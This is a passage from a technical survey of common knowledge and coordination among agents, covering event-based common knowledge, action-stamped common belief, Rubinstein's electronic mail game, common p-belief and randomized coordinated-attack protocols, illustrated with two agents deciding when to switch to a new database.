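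For example, Alice has promised Bob to keep enough collateral in an account, and Bob can check the balance at every step. The hypothesis is that from some point on the account always holds enough. Bob can never be sure of this, because another shortfall is always possible. But he can affirm the hypothesis while the balance is sufficient, suspend judgement during a shortfall, and give up on it permanently at the third shortfall. He then changes position at most five times after first affirming it. If there is only one shortfall, the hypothesis is true, and Bob eventually affirms it and never retracts it again. Namachivayam says that Bob can inductively know it.

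Common inductive knowledge is defined in the same circular way as ordinary common knowledge, with "everyone can inductively know" in place of "everyone knows". The scientists' problem has a solution exactly when some condition implies the hypothesis, holds in at least one possible world, and can be settled by every scientist through this kind of trial and error, within their own limit. The hypothesis can become common inductive knowledge in every world where a solution leads them to affirm it. If there are finitely many worlds and the scientists can change position often enough, a single rule succeeds in every world where success is possible.

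Namachivayam suggests a use in networks where fewer than half of the agents are faulty or dishonest. A majority vote over the agents' current statements would then settle on affirming the hypothesis exactly when the honest agents do. This suits statements that agents can retract with little loss. It helps A and B less, because an agent may not know when it has settled on its final position, and switching too early carries a penalty of 9.

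## Common knowledge tied to events and actions instead of a shared moment

If a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive, A and B never have common knowledge that A sent it, because they would both have to acquire that knowledge at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses define event-based common knowledge, which removes the shared instant and uses what A knows when it sends the message and what B knows when it receives it. When A sends the message, A knows that B will know it was sent once B receives it. On receiving it, B knows that A knew this, and so on without end.

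### The definition, applied to one message

Each agent gets an event of its own, written ψ_A for A and ψ_B for B. It can be any event that the agent always notices when it happens, such as sending or receiving a particular message. The levels for a fact φ are then:

| Notation | When it holds |
|---|---|
| K_A@ψ_A φ | ψ_A occurs at some time in the run, and whenever it occurs, A knows φ |
| E@ φ | K_A@ψ_A φ and K_B@ψ_B φ both hold |
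| C@ φ | E@ φ, E@E@ φ and all further levels hold |

The circular definition also carries over with E@ in place of E, so C@ φ is the weakest X for which X ≡ E@(φ ∧ X). Each line of the table describes a whole run, so it holds throughout the run or not at all. φ doesn't become common knowledge at a single moment, because A has its part when it sends and B has its part when it receives. The new definition agrees with the old one where nobody's knowledge changes over time.

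Let S be the fact that A sends the message at some point in the run. The message always arrives. If S is true, A knows S when sending the message and B knows S when receiving it, so S implies E@ S. Gonczarowski and Moses prove an induction rule for the new definition: if a fact implies E@ of itself, it also implies C@ of itself. S is therefore event-based common knowledge in every run where it is true. If A sends the message only in runs where the new database passes its tests, then S implies that the database passes, so the fact that it passes is also event-based common knowledge in those runs where A sends the message.

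The row of runs that blocked ordinary common knowledge still leads to a run in which A has not sent anything ten seconds after the start. That no longer matters, because in each run we check only the moments when A sends and B receives. At those moments A has sent the message, however late.

Under the new definition, the longer correspondence also produces common knowledge. Suppose A sends a message when its clock reads 5 and gets B's answer when it reads 9, and each message includes the clock readings from the one it answers, as an email reply includes the earlier email. A and B never gain ordinary common knowledge that the round trip took four seconds, but they do gain event-based common knowledge of it, A when it sends its next message and B when it receives that message.

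### Why the messages still have to arrive

Events co-occur if, in every possible run, either all of them happen, perhaps at different times, or none does. Suppose a fact φ is true whenever one particular agent's event occurs at some point in the run. Gonczarowski and Moses prove (Theorem 3) that φ is then event-based common knowledge every time any of the agents' events occurs if and only if those events co-occur.

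One direction of the proof uses the induction rule. If the events co-occur, each agent that notices its own event knows that both events happen. That fact is therefore event-based common knowledge, and φ follows from it. The other direction comes from the definition: K_B@ψ_B φ requires B's event to happen, so A can't have its part of the common knowledge in a run where B's event never happens.

"A sends" and "B receives" co-occur if and only if delivery is guaranteed, meaning that the message arrives in every run where A sends it. The delay can be uncertain. If the message can get lost, A doesn't know when sending it that B will ever receive it. A therefore doesn't know that E@ S holds, so the second level, E@E@ S, fails even in runs where the message arrives.

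Choosing different events doesn't help, because no suitable pair exists. Suppose A's event is receiving B's acknowledgement and B's event is receiving A's message. If the acknowledgement gets lost, B's event happens without A's. More generally, if there were two events such that whenever one happened the other did too, sooner or later, and neither happened unless a message got through, each agent could switch when its own event happened. Then if one agent switched, the other eventually would too. Halpern and Moses proved that no protocol can guarantee this when messages can fail.

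Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a defect. When messages can get lost, agents lose both common knowledge and its benefits, so in their view, a notion that agents could still attain should not be called common knowledge.

### Attack at sundown

Two generals want to attack a city together at sundown, if conditions are right, and each must start preparing at least an hour ahead. Around noon the first general learns whether conditions will be right and sends an emissary with the news. The emissary always arrives, but the trip takes between one and two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Both generals want to avoid preparing for nothing, attacking alone or attacking in bad conditions.

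If the generals wait for ordinary common knowledge that conditions are right, they will still be waiting at sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But they do have event-based common knowledge of this, the first general when she sends the emissary and the second when he receives him. If each prepares at that point, both are ready in time, and neither has a reason to do anything else.

Gonczarowski and Moses admit that one can see this plan works without a new theory of knowledge. Their Theorem 7 covers a family of such games with different delays, deadlines and ways of learning about the conditions. It assumes that a failed attack is infinitely bad. If the generals tell each other everything they know, and each attacks as soon as it has its part of event-based common knowledge that conditions are right and that both of their events come early enough, their strategies form an equilibrium.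 These strategies do at least as well as any others that never lead to a failed attack. An equilibrium with a positive expected payoff exists only if the generals can reach this event-based common knowledge.

The right events are not always obvious. In one of the games, the second general may be absent, and only messages sent at the very start arrive in time. The first general reports whether conditions are good, and the second, if present, sends "I'm alive!" without waiting for that report. The first attacks if conditions are good and the second's message arrives, and the second attacks on hearing that conditions are good.

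The proof takes "I am attacking now" as each general's event. If the strategies never lead to a failed attack, these events co-occur, and the result follows from Theorem 3. This is close to Halpern and Moses's proof that generals who always attack together have common knowledge of the attack, with "at the same moment" relaxed to "each in time". The result depends on requiring a guarantee that no attack fails. When losses are finite, such as the 9 that A or B loses by switching alone, Gonczarowski and Moses say that an analogous result holds with common p-belief tied to events in the same way. Common p-belief replaces "knows" with "assigns probability at least p".

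In another of their games, the first general's deadline to attack passes before any message could reach the second general, so she has to attack while he still knows nothing about it.

### The older view that teamwork needs common belief

That possibility conflicts with what was long the standard account of teamwork in AI. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following the rules of the road, but only drivers in a convoy are doing something together. The standard account explained this difference by common belief, which these writers usually call "mutual belief".

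Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argue for this with a convoy of two cars, in which one driver leads until the other recognises the way home. It isn't enough for the drivers to commonly believe that each will do his part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if this never happens, the follower may see an unexpected turn by the leader as a sign that it has. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may think the follower has recognised the way and drive on. Even if neither would make such a mistake, each may still worry that the other would, and so on to deeper levels.

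Their remedy is a joint commitment. The team members commonly believe that they haven't reached the goal yet and that they all want to. A member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must try to make this common belief. Until they have common belief that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, each can rely on the others either to be working towards it or to be trying to spread the news. A joint intention is a joint commitment to do something while commonly believing throughout that they are doing it. This standard is demanding because, as Levesque and colleagues note, suspicion at any level destroys common belief, even one party's belief that the other thinks the first is suspicious.

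*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) requires common belief for a different purpose. A group can't carry out a plan unless its members agree on how, so they must have common belief in a recipe, a set of steps that would achieve the goal, though the recipe may be incomplete. If Kate and Dan make dinner together, with Kate making the appetiser, Dan the lasagne and both of them the dessert, they need common belief about how they will make the dessert. Neither needs to know how the other will make their own dish, but they can't both use the same pan at once.

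Programmers built these ideas into working systems. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a program for teams of software agents. STEAM is based mainly on joint intentions, and team members may send messages to establish common belief.

### The general who sets traps

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) trace the standard view to a simple argument. Each member does its part only if it believes the others will do theirs. Everyone can work this out about everyone else, so they must all believe that they all believe it, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern reply with a story.

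General Y finds an enemy camped in a valley. Her troops are too weak to win alone. General Z will pass through at noon the next day, but he doesn't know about the enemy, and Y must move on before he arrives. Her training covers this situation. She sets traps to slow the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that Z has been captured, and concludes that the enemy will escape. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks. The traps stop the retreat, and the enemy is defeated.

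Y and Z defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief about what they were doing. Before noon Z didn't know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 on Y thought Z wasn't coming. The argument for common belief rests on the false assumption that everyone must have the relevant beliefs at the same time. Y needed to believe in Z's part when she set the traps, and Z needed to believe in Y's part when he attacked.

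The generals' shared training isn't essential, though a defender of shared plans could say it gave them a common belief in the procedure they had both learned. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that Y could have invented the plan on the spot, so long as her messenger was sure to reach Z.

They call what the generals did have "action-stamped common belief". A group has action-stamped common belief in a fact φ if every member, whenever it acts towards the group's plan, believes φ, believes that every member believes φ whenever that member acts, and so on. An agent can act several times. In a second version of the story, Y sets traps first south of a town and then west of it, and she needs the beliefs on both occasions. The group can also change, as when firefighters start work without knowing which others will join them.

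Friedenberg and Halpern then prove that this state is necessary and sufficient for one property that they assume joint behaviour has, though they don't define joint behaviour itself. The property is that whenever a member acts towards the plan, it believes that all members will do what they are supposed to do, when they are supposed to do it. This excludes two incompetent crooks who, unaware of each other, each disable half of a bank's security systems on the same day. The property holds throughout a system if and only if the members have action-stamped common belief, throughout the system, that everyone will do their part.

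The proof is short. If the property holds in every possible run, it holds in every run that Y considers possible when she sets the traps. So she believes that Z will have the right belief when he acts, and each further level follows in the same way. Conversely, the hierarchy implies the property because the property is its first level. The theorem holds for any fact in place of "everyone will do their part", so we learn little from it about teamwork in particular. It does show that once the first level holds in every possible run, the rest of the infinite hierarchy follows without further assumptions.

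How much this proves about teamwork depends on whether the property is right. Friedenberg and Halpern accept the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's point that some cooperation doesn't require being sure that others will do their part, but say they mean a stricter kind. A and B cooperate in the looser way, since each is willing to switch at 90% confidence. The property may also be too weak. A driver who enters a junction on green believes that the others will stop on red, so if we counted obeying the lights as a group plan, traffic would be joint behaviour too. Friedenberg and Halpern say that joint behaviour may require more than belief, and something like the convoy's duty to report is a good candidate for another requirement.

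### Where the two notions disagree

Event-based common knowledge requires that every agent's event happens. Action-stamped common belief concerns only what agents believe if and when they act, so it holds trivially in a system where nobody ever acts. It also permits false beliefs. If Z had been captured before Y set the traps, and Y didn't know, Y would have had the same beliefs while setting them. The generals could still have had action-stamped common belief that both would do their part, even though the enemy would have escaped.

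This explains why the two notions differ on Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which two players' computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. According to Gonczarowski and Moses, action-stamped common belief holds there and their own notion, event-based common knowledge, doesn't. A single unreliable message shows the difference. Suppose A switches when it sends the message, and B switches if the message arrives. Each agent, if it switches, believes at that moment that A sent the message, so this fact is action-stamped common belief even if the message gets lost. It isn't event-based common knowledge, because B's event, switching, may never happen.

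But the belief A needs is that both agents will switch, and A doesn't have it, because it knows the message may not arrive. If we replace belief with knowledge, treat the agents' actions as their events, and let φ be "both of us act", the two notions coincide in every run where any agent acts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to build "the other agent acts too" into the definition or into the fact φ.

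### Whether this answers the original question

The event-based definition doesn't refute the impossibility theorem. Under uncertain timing, A and B still can't get common knowledge in the old sense, and they still need it if they must act at exactly the same moment, as both pairs of authors accept. If it would be disastrous for one of them to be alone on the new database for even a second, event-based common knowledge would not be enough.

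Gonczarowski and Moses make a good case that the old definition required the wrong thing in most other settings. The sundown generals need exactly the state they define, and that state still supports other uses of common knowledge, including a version of Aumann's theorem that people with common knowledge of each other's opinions must agree. The change is also smaller than the word "redefinition" suggests, because Halpern and Moses had already described eventual common knowledge, where each agent knows the fact at some point in the run, and the new definition specifies which point. It therefore replaces the question of whether agents can attain common knowledge rather than answering it, but it does help to answer what they need in order to coordinate.

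Tying common knowledge to events doesn't explain every case in which a fact seems public but isn't common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses an example of Lederman's in which timing plays no part. Two game-show contestants, Roman and Columba, can see each other and a toy sailboat with a 300 cm mast. If both press a button and the mast is over 100 cm tall, each wins $1,000; otherwise anyone who presses pays $100. Neither can judge heights exactly. If the margin of error is 5 cm, then for all Roman knows, the mast looks 295 cm tall to Columba, in which case for all she knows, it looks 290 cm tall to him. This chain of possibilities reaches 100 cm after about forty steps, so it isn't common knowledge that the mast is over 100 cm tall. Tying each contestant's knowledge to the moment of looking doesn't change this, because the chain arises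 from possible errors in judging height and involves no delays.

Bozdag and Roy instead go back to Lewis to explain what makes a fact public. On their reading, a fact is public if some shared situation gives everyone a reason to believe it, a reason to believe that the others have such a reason, and so on. A person can have a good reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false, so the forty steps are not a problem. This seems a better account of the everyday idea of a public fact. But reasons that leave room for error can't support a guarantee. They are enough for Roman and Columba, who should press if they think the chance of winning is at least one in eleven.

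### Agents that hand work to each other

Suppose A copies the data to the new database, B checks the copy, and a third agent, C, then moves the users over. If only the order matters, they need much less than common knowledge. Ben-Zvi and Moses (2012), in *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination*, report that to guarantee a fixed order of responses to some trigger, the last agent must know that the one before it knows, and so on back to the first agent, which must know that the trigger occurred. Without clocks, this takes a chain of messages that passes through the agents in order. C needs one more level of knowledge than B, but the number of levels is finite, and if a message gets lost, the work stops.

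If A's own step does harm when nobody continues, for instance because A has to freeze the old database before copying it, A needs to know that B will take over. That calls for event-based common knowledge. Guaranteed delivery of the handover note is not enough, because B starting work is the event that has to co-occur with A's step. If B is an LLM agent that misreads the note in even one possible run, the two events don't co-occur, and A can know only that B is highly likely to continue.

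However, A doesn't have to be running when B starts. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a film character who sends a letter in 1885 for delivery in 1955, long after his death. The letter's content is event-based common knowledge between him when he sends it and his friend when it arrives. The same is true for an agent that shuts down after leaving its note, provided the facts in the note will still be true when B reads it. "The copy was complete at noon" is safer than "the copy is up to date", which may no longer be true by then.

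Requiring ordinary common belief could make agents refuse work that they could safely do. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine rescuers who enter a collapsed building and secure parts of the roof so that a robot can remove it. The way they secure the roof makes it more dangerous to leave before the robot has finished. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes nearly eight. By then, for all the robot knows, they have given up on it. A robot that requires common belief would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. A robot that checks only what the rescuers believed when they secured the roof would start at once.

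Common belief is more useful here as a goal for agents reporting a failure than as a condition for starting. If B finds that the copy is corrupt, action-stamped common belief doesn't require B to tell A, and A may leave the old database frozen. Under the rule that Levesque and colleagues give for convoys, B would have to report the problem. General Y's mistaken belief at 11:30 did no harm only because her part was over. When work passes back and forth between agents, each one needs the right beliefs every time it acts, so news of a failure matters until the last step.

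Some handovers also have time limits, so it isn't enough to know that the next agent will act eventually. Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, describe a car wash with three robots. One washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, another washes the right side in 6, and a third dries the car once both have finished, but no more than 5 minutes after the first of them finishes. The left-hand robot must start at most 3 minutes before the right-hand one and at most 7 minutes after it. When the left-hand robot starts, it has to know that the dryer will start 4 to 9 minutes later. For the right-hand robot, the range is 6 to 11 minutes. Because each robot needs to know something different, Gonczarowski and Moses define timely common knowledge as a set of linked conditions, one for each robot. If each robot starts as soon as its condition holds, they meet all the limits and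 finish the car as early as possible.

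## How much coordination near-common knowledge allows

A and B will each switch if they are at least 90% confident that the other will. But even a long exchange of acknowledgements can leave two agents too far from common knowledge to act, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with an example called the electronic mail game.

### The electronic mail game

Suppose the new database has a 0.5 chance of being ready, and only A learns whether it is. If it is ready, A and B have the same payoffs as before. If it isn't, an agent that switches loses 9 whatever the other does. When the database is ready, A's machine automatically sends B a message, B's machine acknowledges it, A's machine acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a 0.01 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages its own machine has sent and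 decides whether to switch.

| Messages sent in total | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the database isn't ready | 0.5 |
| 1 | A's message got lost | 0.005 |
| 2 | A's message arrived, B's acknowledgement got lost | 0.00495 |
| 3 | two messages arrived, the third got lost | 0.00490 |
| and so on | one more message arrived each time | 0.99 times the line above |

If the database isn't ready, A knows this and stays. If B has received nothing, then either the database isn't ready or A's message got lost. B gives a probability of 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99, to the database not being ready, so B stays too.

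Now suppose A's machine has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost (probability 0.005) or the acknowledgement did (0.00495). A therefore gives a probability of 0.005/0.00995, or about 0.503, to the message having been lost, in which case B has received nothing and will stay. Since A is less than 50% confident that B will switch, its expected payoff from switching is about −4 at best, so A stays.

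B is in the same position after sending one acknowledgement and hearing nothing more. It assigns a probability of 0.503 to the acknowledgement having been lost, in which case A is still waiting for its first reply and will stay, so B stays. The same reasoning applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on. Every exchange ends with a lost message, so both agents always end up waiting for a reply, and neither ever switches.

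If the network delivers 99% of messages, A is right to be 99% confident before sending its message that it will arrive. If no reply comes, A knows that either its message or B's acknowledgement was lost. A's message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because B only sends an acknowledgement if A's message arrives. If the network loses each message with probability ε, the probability that A's message was lost, given that no reply came, is 1/(2 − ε), which is more than a half however reliable the network is.

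The two generals couldn't attack because they insisted on a guarantee. A and B don't switch even though they would accept a one in ten chance of switching alone. Morris and Shin note that this makes Rubinstein's result stronger than the older one.

### One message and no reply

Suppose instead that A sends a single message when the database is ready, and B's machine doesn't acknowledge it. A gets no further evidence, so it remains 99% confident that the message arrived. If B switches whenever it receives the message, A's expected payoff from switching is 0.90, as it is under any rule that leaves A switching alone in one case out of 100. If B receives the message, it knows that the database is ready and that A is switching, so it gains 1 by switching. If B receives nothing, it is 99% sure that the database isn't ready, so it stays.

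This pair of rules is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by departing from it alone. The agents coordinate in 99% of the cases where the database is ready. If an agent that switches alone loses M, the rules remain an equilibrium as long as the probability of a message getting lost is below 1/(M + 1), which is 10% for A and B.

The depth of agents' mutual knowledge is a poor predictor of whether they coordinate. After the single message arrives, A and B both know that the database is ready, but A doesn't know that B knows. They switch with mutual knowledge of depth 1, but in Rubinstein's game they don't switch even after fifty successful messages have given them mutual knowledge of depth 50.

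### Common p-belief

Common p-belief is a measure that does separate the two designs. For a fact to be common p-belief, each agent must give it a probability of at least p, each must be at least p confident that they all do, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet proposed it in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989) as an approximation to common knowledge.

Nobody has to check the levels one at a time, because Monderer and Samet proved that common p-belief has an equivalent definition, which Kajii and Morris (1997) set out in *Common p-Belief*. An event is p-evident (also called evident p-belief) if, whenever it happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to its having happened. A fact is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to assign the fact a probability of at least p. Common knowledge can arise in the same way,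 from an event that everyone is sure to notice.

If p is 0.9, it stays at 0.9 at every level, rather than falling to 0.81 at the second and further after that, because each level depends on the same event. Whenever that event happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to it having happened, and therefore at least p to everyone else being able to draw the same conclusion.

With a single message, the relevant event is "A's message arrived". When it happens, B is certain of it and A is 99% confident, so it is 0.99-evident. It also implies that the database is ready. Whenever the message arrives, this is therefore common 0.99-belief, which is more than the 0.9 the agents need.

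Endless acknowledgements provide no such event. Suppose a 0.9-evident event F made both agents at least 90% confident that the database is ready. Of all the cases in which F happens, take the one with the fewest messages. It can't be the case with no messages, because A then knows that the database isn't ready. So the last message in this case got lost, and the agent that should have received it is still waiting. If that agent has sent a message, it gives a probability of 0.503 to its own last message having been lost. If it is B and has sent nothing, it gives 0.99 to the database not being ready. Either way, it gives a probability above one half to a case with fewer messages, in which F doesn't happen. So F isn't 0.9-evident. The same argument works with any p of at least one half in place of 0.9.

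### Why common p-belief is enough to act on

An outcome is p-dominant if each agent does best to play its part whenever it is at least p confident that the others will play theirs. Switching together is 0.9-dominant for A and B. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short proof that if the payoffs are common p-belief, there is an equilibrium in which the agents play the p-dominant outcome. Suppose A and B both switch whenever they are at least 90% confident that some suitable 0.9-evident event has happened. When it has happened, both are at least 90% confident that it has, so each is at least 90% confident that the other is switching, which makes switching worthwhile.

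The result extends to any game with finitely many agents and actions. Suppose an outcome is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that any agent who deviated alone would do worse. Then the outcome is p-dominant for some p below 1, so it remains an equilibrium outcome when the payoffs are only common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1.

Oyama's argument also proves the converse for a game with A and B's payoffs. An equilibrium can have both agents switch in a given situation only if it is common 0.9-belief in that situation that the database is ready. So when each agent decides for itself, the two need common 0.9-belief to coordinate on switching, but not common knowledge. Common 0.9-belief only makes this coordination possible, because there is also an equilibrium in which both agents always stay, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they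 should play.

### When closeness to common knowledge is not needed, and when it fails

Morris and Shin attribute the coordination failure in Rubinstein's game to a combination of two features. The agents decide after seeing the messages instead of committing to a rule beforehand, and an agent that stays doesn't share the loss of an agent that switches alone. Removing either feature restores coordination, even if the machines still acknowledge every message.

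If A and B commit in advance to a rule that A switches whenever the database is ready and B switches if it has received at least one message, they will coordinate in 99% of the cases where the database is ready. A would want to back out only when no reply came, and the commitment prevents it from doing so. Morris and Shin conclude that agents who can be relied on to follow their instructions don't need common p-belief, just a network that usually works. The assumption that agents follow their instructions fits a fixed script better than an LLM agent, which may reconsider when an expected reply doesn't arrive.

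Now suppose the agents make no commitment, but B also loses 9 if it stays while A switches. Staying is then risky too, and the confidence an agent needs to switch falls from M/(M + 1) to M/(2M + 1), which is 9/19 or about 0.474. After sending one message and hearing nothing, A is 0.497 confident that B received it, which is just above the threshold. A therefore switches, and the rule that needed a commitment before is now an equilibrium.

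It matters that this threshold is below a half. Morris and Shin report a general result for agents who share a common prior, meaning that they all started from the same probability distribution. If a fact has probability 1 − δ and p is below a half, then the probability that the fact is common p-belief is at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p),

however the agents communicate. For example, if the database is ready with probability 0.99, then it is common 0.4-belief that it is ready with probability at least 0.97. Nothing similar holds once p reaches a half. In Rubinstein's game the database could be 98% likely to be ready and it would still never be common 0.5-belief.

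Near-common knowledge can also fail to produce coordination when the agents have a continuous range of actions. In Morris and Shin's example, two retired generals meet on a long street with an open-air bar at 0 and a restaurant at 1. They want to be near each other, and both prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other relies on a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time, so the weather is always common 0.99-belief.

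Each general does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be. If the visitor plans to go to 0 on a dry forecast and 1 on a wet one, the host should stand at 0.01 when it is dry and 0.99 when it is wet. The visitor's best reply to that is 0.0198 and 0.9802. Each round of adjustment shrinks the gap between the dry spot and the wet spot by 2%, so the only stable plan has no gap, and the generals ignore the weather. This happens with any imperfect forecast, however accurate.

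The result is mathematically correct, but it depends on the generals pursuing very small gains. If the host's payoff is measured by squared distance, he gains 0.0001 by moving from 0 to 0.01 on a dry day. If the street had benches only at every tenth of its length, he would do best to stay at 0, and the original plan would be stable. Designers can restrict software agents in the same way by giving them a short list of permitted actions, such as switching on the hour, instead of a continuous range.

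Small errors of measurement are harder to remove. Kajii and Morris describe two people who each read a position on a circle, with readings that differ by at most a small amount ε. Suppose a fact is false when the readings fall within a certain stretch of the circle. If ε is zero, the fact is common p-belief whenever it is true. But if p is above a half and ε is positive and small enough, the fact is never common p-belief, even when both readings are on the opposite side of the circle. Someone whose reading is at the edge of the stretch thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be inside or outside it. So each level of belief requires the readings to be ε(2p − 1) further from the edge than the previous level did, and eventually no part of the circle is far enough away.

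A and B would have this problem if each measured the new database's error rate separately and switched only when its own measurement was below some limit. They can avoid it if A alone measures the rate and sends B the result, which leaves only the single message to worry about.

### A secret random threshold

All these calculations depend on knowing how often messages get lost. Morris and Shin note that designers of computer protocols usually want a bound that holds in every case, which a good average doesn't provide. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a protocol with such a bound in the 1990s. Aspnes (2020) explains how it works in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*.

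Two agents each start with a yes or a no, and both send a message in each of R rounds. If either starts with no, both must stay. If both start with yes and every message arrives, both must switch. An adversary that knows the protocol chooses which messages get lost, but it can't see the agents' random choices or adapt to them. The aim is to minimize the worst-case probability that exactly one agent switches. No protocol can make this probability zero, since that would solve the two generals' problem.

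The protocol has three parts:

1. Each agent keeps track of a level. The level is 0 until the agent hears from the other, and from then on it is one more than the highest level that the agent knows the other has reached. Every message includes everything its sender knows.
2. Before the first round, A picks a key at random from the whole numbers 1 to R and includes it in all its messages.
3. After the last round, an agent switches if it knows the key, knows that both agents started with yes, and has a level at least as high as the key.

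The agents' final levels can differ by at most one. If A is at level 6, it must have heard that B reached level 5. Suppose R is 10 and B did stop at level 5:

| Key | A, at level 6 | B, at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | switches | switches |
| 6 | switches | stays |
| 7 to 10 | stays | stays |

They disagree only if the key is exactly 6, which has probability 1/10. The adversary can control the levels by choosing which messages to drop, but it doesn't know the key, so the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R.

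The levels are the depths of knowledge from the two generals' problem. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that an agent finishes at level n exactly when it knows E^(n−1) of the agents' starting answers and doesn't know E^n of them. Varghese and Lynch's protocol is therefore the rule "switch if we have reached depth 10" with a random number in place of 10. Some pattern of lost messages still leaves one agent just above the threshold and the other just below, but the adversary has to guess the threshold.

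This protection also makes the agents sometimes miss an opportunity. If every message arrives in the first five of ten rounds and none arrives after that, both agents finish at level 5. They both switch half the time and both stay the other half, though both knew by the end of the first round that they wanted to switch.

The bound of 1/R also applies only to agents who follow the rule. A knows the key, so if its level only just reaches the key, A has reason to fear that B is one level short and might prefer to stay if it were free to choose.

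### Why no protocol can do better

Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can reduce the worst-case probability of disagreement, d, below 1/(R + 1). In Aspnes's version of their proof, an agent that has heard nothing switches with probability at most d. Suppose A finishes at level k. For all A knows, B stopped at level k − 1. In that case A's probability of switching can't exceed B's by more than d, or they would disagree too often. So each level adds at most d to the probability of switching. An agent that receives every message reaches level R and has to switch for certain, so (R + 1)d must be at least 1.

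That left a small gap between what the protocol achieves and what the proof rules out. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed it in 2026 by showing that d is always at least 1/R. They also work through a row of runs, but they start from a probability of 0. An agent that has heard nothing has to stay for certain because, for all it knows, the other started with no, which would require it to stay. The probability has to rise from 0 to 1 in R steps of at most d, so d is at least 1/R, and Varghese and Lynch's protocol is the best possible.

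Protecting against the worst case therefore takes many rounds. Reducing the risk of a mismatch to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to one in a million takes a million.

A more reliable network helps a great deal. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider networks where at least one message gets through in every round. This isn't enough to guarantee coordination, as Godard and Perdereau showed, but the lower bound on disagreement falls from 1/R to a constant times 1/3^R. It falls because the row of possible runs triples in length with each round, which lets the probability of switching rise in much smaller steps.

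### Messages lost by chance

The results change again if messages are lost independently at random. In *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (2025), Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum worked out the best possible protocols for two agents in this setting. The task is again consensus, so the agents must both choose 0 or both choose 1, and if they prefer the same value, they must choose it.

When at most half of all messages get lost, a simple rule is optimal. Each agent chooses 1 if it knows that either agent prefers 1, and 0 otherwise. If their preferences differ, the agents disagree only if every message from the one that prefers 1 gets lost. With a loss probability of q, the probability of this is q^r after r rounds. If 1% of messages get lost, two rounds reduce the risk to one in 10,000. Against an adversary, Varghese and Lynch's protocol would need 10,000 rounds to reach the same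 risk.

When more than half of the messages get lost, a less intuitive rule works better. Each agent adopts the other's preference if it receives a message and otherwise keeps its own. The agents then agree if exactly one message arrives but disagree if both arrive, because they swap preferences. At a loss rate of 90%, the probability of disagreement after one round is 0.82, compared with 0.90 under the simpler rule.

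With more than two agents, repeating the best one-round rule is no longer the best way to use several rounds. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026), by Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, studies groups in which each broadcast reaches either everyone or no one. If each broadcast is lost with probability q, a two-round procedure for n agents needs at most n broadcasts and fails with probability q^n, the lowest possible for that number of broadcasts. With three agents and a 1% loss rate, the probability of failure is one in a million.

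### Choosing the risk, the rounds and the acknowledgements

The payoffs determine how much risk A and B can tolerate. Switching without waiting for a reply is worthwhile for A only if the chance that the message fails is below 1/(M + 1), which is 10% in their case. If the network loses 20% of messages and A sends only one, A's expected payoff from switching is −1. If A sends two copies and B switches on receiving either, both copies fail with probability 0.04 and the expected payoff is 0.6. A third copy raises it to 0.92. With r copies, the expected payoff is 1 − (M + 1)q^r, where q is the chance that any one copy is lost.

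This formula assumes that the copies fail independently. Congestion or an outage can destroy all the copies sent within the same minute, in which case extra copies add little. Spreading them over time or sending them by different routes reduces this risk. If the designer has no trustworthy estimate of the loss rate, and the agents will follow their instructions, the random threshold is the safer choice. A's average loss is then at most 9/R whichever messages are lost, or 0.09 with 100 rounds.

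Acknowledgements are harmful in Rubinstein's game because their number has no fixed limit. Suppose instead that B acknowledges A's message once and both agents know that no further message will follow. A switches if it receives the acknowledgement, and B switches after sending it. This is an equilibrium because B is 99% confident that the acknowledgement will arrive. The agents then coordinate in 98% of the cases where the database is ready, compared with 99% without any acknowledgement, and each further message would lower the rate by about another percentage point.

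The acknowledgement also changes which agent risks switching alone. With a single message it is A, but with one acknowledgement it is B, because A doesn't switch until it hears from B. The agent that sends the last message always acts without confirmation, so a designer should give that role to whichever agent has less to lose by acting alone.

An acknowledgement is worth sending if it carries information that affects the decision, such as that B has enough disk space for the new database. If it only confirms receipt, the agents do better without it. A can still collect such confirmations for its logs, as long as it doesn't read them until after it has decided.

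## Whether rational agents need common knowledge to act together

Rubinstein's electronic mail game assumes that A and B both maximise their expected payoff. It also assumes that each is certain that the other does, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that this second assumption is what keeps the agents from switching, and that agents can be perfectly rational without meeting it.

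### Three claims that conflict

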